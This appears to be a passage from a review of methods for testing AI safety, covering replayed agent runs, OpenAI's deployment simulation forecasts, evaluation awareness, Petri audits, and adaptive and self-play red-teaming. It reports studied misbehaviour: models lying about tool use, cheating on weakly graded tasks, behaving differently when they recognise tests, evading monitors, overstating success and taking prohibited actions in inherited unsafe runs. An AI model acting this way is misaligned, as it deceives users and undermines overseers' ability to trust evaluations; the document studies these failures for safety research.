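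*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how models respond to harmful material on subjects such as finance and sports. With neutral instructions, models gave misaligned answers between 0% and 4.8% of the time. An instruction to continue in the same way raised Gemini's rate by about 45 percentage points, whether the harmful material appeared as the assistant's earlier replies or as tool output. With the same instruction, Grok's rate reached 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the material appeared as its own replies, but stayed below 2% when it appeared as tool output. When an evaluator tells a model to "continue" an old transcript, the results may therefore reflect the effect of that word.

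In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) used such an instruction with agents. They had a modified version of Qwen write the beginnings of unsafe runs in 20 scenarios, then asked four other systems to continue them. Those systems took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of the runs they inherited. The inherited runs also produced more harm than direct requests for the same harmful goal, by 5 to 45 percentage points. A model that refuses a harmful request may therefore still go along with it when the work seems to have already started.

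The higher figures are failure rates after an unsafe history, so they don't measure how often the agent fails in use. If one task in 1,000 came with such a history and the agent then failed 70% of the time, these cases would add only 0.07 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Twenty scenarios are also too few to measure the normal failure rate well, because zero failures in 20 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often unsafe runs begin naturally.

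The study's histories, though written by another model, are nevertheless a realistic test of agents that take over work from other agents. Reports that OpenAI agents had exchanged strategies on unauthorised message boards prompted the study. Evaluators have good reason to include another model's text in a test when such text is part of normal use, provided the test's mix of safe and unsafe histories resembles the mix in normal use.

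A history written by another model can also make the tested model look safer than it is. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that places a model partway through a series of misaligned actions it didn't take. The model passes if it reports them instead of carrying on. To pass consistently, a misaligned model would have to distinguish the planted history from its own misbehaviour, report the planted actions every time and never report its own. Doing all this would be hard, but the test does depend on models being unable to tell whose actions they are reading. Khullar and colleagues found that models overrate faulty code mainly when they have just written it themselves, which suggests that a model might readily report another model's misconduct and overlook its own.

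### Recorded agent runs

Recordings are even less flexible for agents than for conversations, because an agent's actions change the files, accounts or web pages it works with next. Suppose a recorded agent deletes a folder and then receives an error because another program needed it. If the tested model instead makes a backup and asks the user for permission, the recording has no answer from the user, and the error no longer makes sense because the folder is still there. From this point the evaluator can't use the recorded tool results to find out what the tested model would do. *CONFETTI* has the same limit, since it looks up function call results in the record instead of executing the calls.

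In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon this happens in software repair, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B on real programming problems. Gonuguntla recorded a run, rebuilt its working environment at a point 30% or 70% of the way through, and let either the other model or, as a control, the original model continue live from there. The rebuilding was almost perfect, with 99.99% of more than 11,000 repeated actions returning the same code as before.

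The table gives the average share of the remaining recorded steps that a live run followed before its first different action.

| Who continued the run | From 30% of the way | From 70% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, continuing its own run | 74% | 86% |
| Small model, taking over from the large one | 8% | 39% |
| Small model, continuing its own run | 27% | 63% |
| Large model, taking over from the small one | 3% | 34% |

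After an early change of model, about three quarters of the runs differed at the first action. The measure compares the text of commands, so some of the differences may have been harmless rewording. The controls show that a recording can also be a poor predictor of what the model that made it will do when run again. Gonuguntla had set both models to give repeatable output, but small numerical differences in how the software ran the smaller one made most of its runs diverge from the recordings.

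Gonuguntla also tried to predict the results of switching models from recordings of each model working alone. The predictions matched the live results at least 97% of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. They missed all three runs that succeeded after a switch, and the two successes they predicted didn't happen. This experiment measures coding ability, and five cases are very few, but rare safety failures create the same problem. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a recording that never contains the harmful action matches the live results 99.9% of the time.

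Recorded runs can still support a narrower kind of test. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut recorded runs off just before a risky decision and ask the tested model for its next thought and action. The test ends with that action, so it doesn't need the missing tool results. The benchmark contains 1,249 such situations, built from 157 recorded runs. Frontier models acted unsafely 27% to 40% of the time when there was no safe way to do what the user asked, and 5% to 7% of the time when there was one.

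Small edits to the recordings allow controlled comparisons that would be hard to arrange live. For example, when Shang and colleagues removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. But the tested model starts from the recorded agent's actions and written reasoning. The results can't show how often the tested model would get into these situations, or whether it would undo the damage at the next step.

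A recorded run is also enough to test a guardrail that can only stop an agent. *SafeMCP* (2026) explains that stopping a run leaves everything before that point unchanged, so the guardrail makes the same decision on a recording as it would live. A guardrail that asks the agent for a different action, or removes some of its tools, changes what happens next and needs a live test. *ATBench* (2026) uses complete recorded runs to test judges and guard models, and doesn't treat the results as a measure of how often agents behave unsafely in deployment.

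### Recorded against live tests of agent safety

No agent-safety benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same models on the same tasks both from recordings and live. The closest evidence compares different benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by how realistic their environments are, from recorded logs to simulated tools, isolated computers and live websites. The more realistic benchmarks consistently report higher rates of unsafe behavior for similar risks. This could be because recordings miss failures, or because the more realistic benchmarks have harder tasks or stricter judges.

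*RT-Safe* (2026) has an agent navigate a simulated city on foot in two modes that differ only in whether the simulation pauses while the model chooses an action. When it doesn't pause, a pedestrian can collide with the agent while it is still deciding, or step into the path it chose from an earlier image. Neither mode is a recording, but a fixed recording has the same weakness as the paused mode, because the next observation is the same however long the tested model takes to decide.

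Gonuguntla's method could supply the missing comparison. An evaluator would restore the environment to its state partway through a reference model's run, let the tested model continue live, and count harmful actions. The tested model would also do the same tasks live from the start and, as a control, continue some of its own interrupted runs. If it caused harm more often when continuing the reference model's runs than its own, the reference model's history would be the likely cause. If rerunning the tools is impractical or dangerous, another model can simulate their results, as OpenAI does, but the simulator's errors would affect the measurement.

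## Regenerating answers in real conversations

An unreleased model has no users, so its developer can't yet count its failures in use, but the developer does have a record of what people said to the previous model. *Deployment simulation*, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, takes real conversations with a released model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The prefix still comes from a reference model, but the tested model writes the reply that the judge grades, and the conversations weren't selected for having gone wrong.

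### From old traffic to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the released model. It keeps each message and everything before it, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking.
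4. For each kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI writes instructions for a model that acts as the grader, then freezes them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on the model's real traffic and compares the rates.

Because the conversations are selected at random, the share of replies flagged can serve directly as a forecast, with no need to convert a rate on hard prompts into a rate on ordinary ones. The method doesn't need importance weights either, since every graded reply is a new sample from the tested model.

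Each conversation stops after one new reply, so the simulation leaves out how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The same graders score both the forecast and the later check, so a failure they always miss would be absent from both the predicted rate and the measured one.

### How the forecasts turned out

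The tests used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast failure rates for the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer, each from conversations with the model before it. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and anything with a file attached, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

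The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
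| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast was within 5% of the new rate of lying about tools, even though that rate had tripled. The last forecast got the direction of change wrong. It covered *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, the forecast implied that this behaviour would become six times rarer, but it became three times as common.

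Williams and colleagues compared the method with *Challenging Prompts*, OpenAI's sets of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on these sets in its system cards and uses them in launch decisions. The sets cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of these, the failure rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, while Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

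Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism. All four models had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the set could not detect changes in the rate in use, which rose or fell by factors of 18, 2.5 and 5.6. GPT-5.4 also passed every prompt on non-violent wrongdoing. Using a line fitted to the three earlier models, the researchers converted that score into a rate of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

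Still, "12 of 13" overstates the method's reliability. Nine of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which the researchers made the forecasts retrospectively. The 13 cases also include only rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

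A developer looking at a forecast would rather know how often a large *predicted* change is correct, and the published rates give a rough estimate. The simulated rate differed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the old and new models in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12. The sample is small, but it suggests that a large predicted change deserves attention.

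### The assumption that nothing changes

A simpler forecast is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast for GPT-5.4 by the probability it assigned to the number of failures the graders later found. The simulation scored better than the simpler forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better).

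A few common failures largely determine that average. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and it also lost substantially on calculator hacking. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average.

The two forecasts also score about the same on other summary measures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change was also wrong by a median factor of about 1.5. Over all three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, mostly because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the real rates was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old model's rates.

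The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the no-change forecast is always off by at least that factor in these categories. But a forecast of no change can't warn of any change, so a developer who relied on it would have had no reason to expect the rise in lying about tools. These results suggest that the simulation contains real information about changes, though its errors are sometimes larger than the changes themselves.

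The researchers registered their hypotheses and forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which makes the weak result more credible. They registered the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After improving the simulation, they replaced those forecasts on April 20, which was after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

Two later corrections weakened the evidence for the method. A copying error had put the registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. The researchers had also made a mistake in the estimates from Challenging Prompts. After the corrections, the simulation still did better than those estimates (p = 0.047, with a better score in six of nine categories), but Williams and colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirmatory because they made the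 corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### A failure nobody had listed

Forecasting only covers failures that someone has already listed, so the third step includes an audit to find the others. The audit's only real test so far has been calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found the behaviour, so the same audit would have caught it before release.

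Calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1 and fairly easy to find, so Williams and colleagues consider finding it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. The finding does show one advantage of regenerating replies over reusing old ones. GPT-5's replies might never have contained calculator hacking, but GPT-5.1 produced it when it answered the same users.

An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers infer that no new kind occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases, and they assume that the audit detects any behaviour with at least ten. The inference fails if the audit can miss a behaviour that appears 20 times.

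OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding those takes a targeted search or a sample weighted towards risky conversations.

### Why the worst forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one, or because the simulation doesn't run the new model as the real product does. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. They then had three rates for each failure:

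- GPT-5.4 answering in GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast
- GPT-5.4 answering in GPT-5.4's conversations, also in the simulation
- GPT-5.4 in real use

The first two differ only in the prefixes, and the last two only in the environment. Suppose the rates for some failure are 20, 10 and 40 per 100,000. The borrowed prefixes doubled the rate, and the unfaithful environment cut it to a quarter. These errors partly cancelled, so the forecast is too low by only a factor of two.

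In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to sample replies and the software that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed.

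This experiment compares chats whose earlier replies came from GPT-5.2 with chats whose earlier replies came from GPT-5.4 itself, a comparison that studies of borrowed histories usually lack. It measures safety rather than capability. The worst error, a factor of 2.5, is much smaller than the eightfold error in the invented painkiller example, but still large compared with the 1.5-fold changes that OpenAI most wants to detect.

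The result may also not carry over to less similar models, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related. The error could be larger late in long conversations than in the sample, which includes opening messages with no earlier replies to reuse. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method will work when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, since people will then ask for different things.

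Usage also changes while a single model is in service. The rate of a typical failure varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one model to the next. For the failures that changed most, the difference between models was larger than the weekly variation. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. Williams and colleagues sampled traffic from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

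### Simulating the tools

An agent may take hundreds of actions to regenerate the next reply. Letting an unreleased model take those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the results of the first model's actions.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the new agent, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could consult four sources:

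- the original session, so that identical actions could get identical results, including any temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To check realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real continuation and the simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

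This is a good result, but it has limits. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might detect things that GPT-5.4 misses. A judge can also detect that two continuations differ without being able to tell which is real. The sample covers only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The original session also helps less when the new agent takes a different path. In Gonuguntla's software experiments, this usually happened at the first action after an early change of model.

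Comparing failure rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its misalignment rates roughly matched those in real use, with differences just about within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't report GPT-5.5's later rates in real use, so this prediction is untested in their paper.

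Even a perfect tool simulator can only show what happens in the kinds of session it starts from. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for long-running work after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. Its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, a problem that short sessions would be unlikely to reveal. OpenAI then built adversarial tests from the incidents and found that improving the model's performance on those tests also made it safer in use. Prompts built from past failures gave poor forecasts in the chat experiments, but they seem useful for fixing a known problem.

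### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only the developer has the private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by volunteers in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reference models here are much older, and the users and their requests may be unrepresentative.

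In the main paper's version of the test, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would fail more often in a category gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are accurate enough to give a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to choose between two similar models.

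Sheahan and Carroll added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. 95% of the predictions were off by at most a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although the users had been talking to models from years earlier. So prefixes from quite different models can still bring out a new model's own failures.

WildChat did far worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure uses raw ratios, which can become very large when one of the rates is near zero, so it probably exaggerates the typical difference. But WildChat also did significantly worse on these categories when measured by a score that allows for small counts.

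The reason is probably that these conversations give an agent little to do. About two thirds of those sampled contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. A public collection of agent sessions, such as SWE-chat, would be a better starting point. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from the staff of Transluce, a research organisation. Severe cases of evading a monitor and of overstating success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. Those rates describe the agents in use at the time, and nobody appears to have checked yet whether regenerating such sessions with a new agent predicts its failures.

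Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which matters for judging whether it deceived someone on purpose. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way, without a fixed list of failures. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and the same order for 53 of 55 pairs.

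Sheahan and Carroll don't know why the two methods agree. Ordinary chats may reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, which appear in ordinary chats too. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and their agreement provides little evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

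There may be an even simpler explanation for the agreement, which is that both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. Any two measures that improved with each generation of models would agree on much of the ranking, whatever they measured. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a stronger test. The researchers also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the WildChat ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share GPT-5.4's bias toward other OpenAI models.

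### When a model recognises a test

Even a test with no distribution shift can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, a problem called *evaluation awareness*. For example, an agent might infer from an odd file name that a grader will read its work, and behave better than usual. Changing the mix of tasks wouldn't help, because the agent would treat the same task differently if a user had sent it.

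Deployment simulation should reduce both distribution shift and evaluation awareness because the prefixes come from real users. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or not. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

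| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

*Scheming* means pursuing hidden goals, and *reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The separate copy's recognition rate was between 98.9% and 100% on all the traditional tests. It mostly relied on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it misjudged real traffic, people were often doing homework or trying out the model.

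Recognisable tests don't always lead the model to think about being tested. The copy recognised every SWE-Bench task, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while doing them. Almost all of the 26.8% for scheming tests comes from a single test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of those samples. In most of the other scheming tests it did so less than 5% of the time, and in several it never did.

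One limitation of the close match between real and simulated traffic is that GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a true pre-release simulation, the new model reads replies that another model wrote, and it might notice that they aren't its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* raised this problem for tests with planted histories. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations.

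### Six models that did worse in tests

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in safety tests than in real situations that called for a similar decision, some substantially lower. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves well in a test and badly in use.

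Awareness of being tested didn't explain the gap by itself. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, improving performance if the stated purpose was correct and worsening it if the purpose was wrong. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that believes a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

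This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment shows only that beliefs about the purpose can change the results, not how much of the gap they cause. The real situations were comparable to the tests but not identical, so part of the gap could still come from ordinary distribution shift.

A week later, an experiment on one of Anthropic's models gave a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

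The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The added line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test and also hinted at what the test measured, and in Hsu and Arnesen's study the test's purpose was the part that mattered. The models also differ, and peralice describes the work as very tentative.

A fixed test can mislead. On a benchmark of traps that models can cheat on by exploiting weak grading, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to be flawed. peralice suspects that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at spotting the traps.

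### Criticism from outside

Developers publish more about how often their models recognise tests than about how this affects the models' behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on these grounds. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, so readers can't tell how to adjust the safety results. The criticism seems fair, and Hsu and Arnesen's results make it more pressing, since the adjustment could go in either direction.

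It isn't necessarily reassuring either when a model says less often that it is being tested. The evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and mentioned it less often.

A deployment forecast avoids some of this uncertainty because anyone with the later traffic can check it, though for now only OpenAI can do so. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts in system cards, together with the rates they later observe. This would at least let outsiders see how often a developer's forecasts were wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists deployment simulation among its current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial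 audits.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), Transluce said its staff would work at OpenAI for six weeks to assess how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce plans to share its conclusions with OpenAI and the public.

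## Tests that adapt to the model being tested

Deployment simulation samples conversations at random, so it measures common failures well and misses very rare ones. To find the rare ones before users do, a tester has to search for them. An *adaptive test* makes the search more efficient by using the tested model's earlier responses to choose the next input. The loop is simple:

1. The tester proposes an input, such as a message or an invented situation.
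2. The tested model writes one or more responses.
3. A judge scores them.
4. The tester uses the scores to choose the next input.
5. The search stops when it finds a failure or uses up its budget.

Suppose a model fails in exactly one of 1,024 situations. A tester who tries them in random order will need about 512 attempts on average to find it. If the tester could learn from each score which half of the remaining situations contained the failure, ten attempts would be enough. Real scores carry much less information, but even a rough sign that the tester is getting closer to the failure can save many attempts.

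The search uses the tested model's own responses, so it can find failures that prompts collected against another model would miss. However, its success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails. In the example, the search always finds a failure within ten attempts, even though the model fails in only 0.1% of situations.

### Petri, an auditor that follows instructions

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an ordinary language model, called the *auditor*, as the tester. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of something to explore, such as whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. The auditor makes a plan, invents the details and starts a conversation with the tested model. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. After each reply it decides what to do next, and it can roll the conversation back to an earlier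 point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version of Petri, which has more than 170 seeds, up to 30 turns per audit and 38 scoring dimensions. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over the tool's development from Anthropic, which has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The seeds run in parallel, so the auditor adapts within a conversation but doesn't use the results of one seed in another.

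In the tool's first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Several models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then changed one part of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders weren't involved. Some tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. This is a good use of an adaptive tool because the search found a behaviour and the controlled changes showed what it depended on.

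The average scores are harder to interpret because they depend on which seeds are included. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds to the original 111. If a model deceives the user in 20 of the original scenarios, and the new ones give it no occasion to deceive, its deception rate falls from 18% to 11% even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary".

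Even in a comparison, the number of scores can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because three judges reading one transcript don't provide three independent samples of the tested model's behaviour. Petri 2.0 produced 1,086 scores per model from 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges.

### A tester trained by reinforcement learning

An auditor like Petri's starts each search with the same habits. Reinforcement learning can change those habits by rewarding a tester model for inputs that make the tested model fail. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared this approach with fixed test conversations on three tasks:

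- whether a model abandons a correct answer after the user wrongly says it is mistaken (73 conversations from the benchmark MT-Bench-101)
- whether it forgets a preference the user stated earlier, such as a food allergy (20 conversations from the benchmark MultiChallenge)
- whether it produces specified harmful text (574 target sentences from AdvBench)

The tested models were Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The tester was a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote one or two user messages per conversation and learned from the tested model's replies. The researchers also tried Qwen3-4B without further training, and a version trained on 140,000 existing conversations to predict which message would produce a given reply.

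The table gives the share of test conversations that produced a failure, averaged over the five tested models.

| Task | Fixed benchmark | Untrained tester | Trained on existing conversations | Adaptive, one message | Adaptive, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.4% | 41.8% | 38.7% |
| Forgetting a preference | 25.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
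| Harmful text | not tested | 3.8% | 14.5% | 76.8% | 35.0% |

The paper's headline figures of 45%, 19% and 77% are from the better adaptive version for each model, so they slightly overstate how well adaptive testing works. But the difference between adaptive testing and the benchmark on the first task is still very large. Llama 3.1 8B and the two smaller Qwen3 models passed all 73 benchmark conversations, and the adaptive tester made each of them fail in 35% to 52% of conversations.

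These results are compatible. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passes 73 independent cases could still fail on up to 4% of similar ones. The adaptive tester then searched for the wording that worked best. It also practised on the same 73 conversations used for its final score, so the score measures how successful the search was, not how the tester would do on new questions. A tester that practised on only one conversation still succeeded about 30% of the time with Mistral, which suggests it had found a fairly general weakness.

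On the memory task, the fixed benchmark found more failures on average than either adaptive version, although the abstract describes the fixed tests as finding few or none. The benchmark found more failures than the adaptive versions on the three smallest models, with failure rates of 35% to 40%. It found fewer on the two largest, where its rate was 5%, or only one failure in 20 conversations, compared with 13% to 16% for the two-message tester.

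The search needed a few thousand queries to each tested model, while running the 73 benchmark conversations once takes only 73 queries. The tester trained on existing conversations needed ten to a hundred times as much data as the adaptive one, but a developer could reuse it for many different tests. Making the tester larger didn't help. On the first task, an 8-billion-parameter version averaged 49% on three of the models, compared with 52% for the original.

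A trained tester also learns to exploit its judge, for the same reason that a policy learns to exploit its reward model. In one version of the harmful-text task, the tester was scored as successful whenever the target sentence appeared in the reply. Its success rate was above 90% on most models, but some of the replies quoted the sentence only to condemn it. For the results in the table, Huang and colleagues used a larger judge than the one in training and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. About 90% of the replies that the judge had flagged as harmful were harmful.

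### When the tester and the tested model train together

In *self-play*, the tested model also learns during the search. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers, and a judge model rewards whichever side won. Half the requests are harmless, and the defender loses if it refuses those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

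The paper proves that if neither side could improve by changing its strategy alone, the defender would give every prompt an answer the judge rates as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender could then do better by refusing. Real training doesn't reach this equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy.

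Liu and colleagues tested the models with fixed prompts and with three automated attack methods that adapt to the model (PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after self-play for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The first two columns of results use fixed prompts from HarmBench.

| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial prompts | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
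|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.2 → 2.0 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| 7B | 16.3 → 4.4 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| 14B | 5.6 → 1.0 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Self-play improved every result, so the benefit isn't limited to the fixed prompts, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Failures on plain requests fell by 72% to 82%, while X-Teaming's success rate fell by only 9% to 30%. After training, the largest model failed on only 1% of plain requests, but X-Teaming still succeeded against it 66% of the time. The smallest of the three trained models was the safest against X-Teaming, while the largest was the safest in every other column.

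The table can't show how much of the difference comes from adaptation, because the tests also differ in other ways. X-Teaming holds a conversation over several turns and used GPT-4o as its judge, while PAIR and AutoDAN used HarmBench's own judge.

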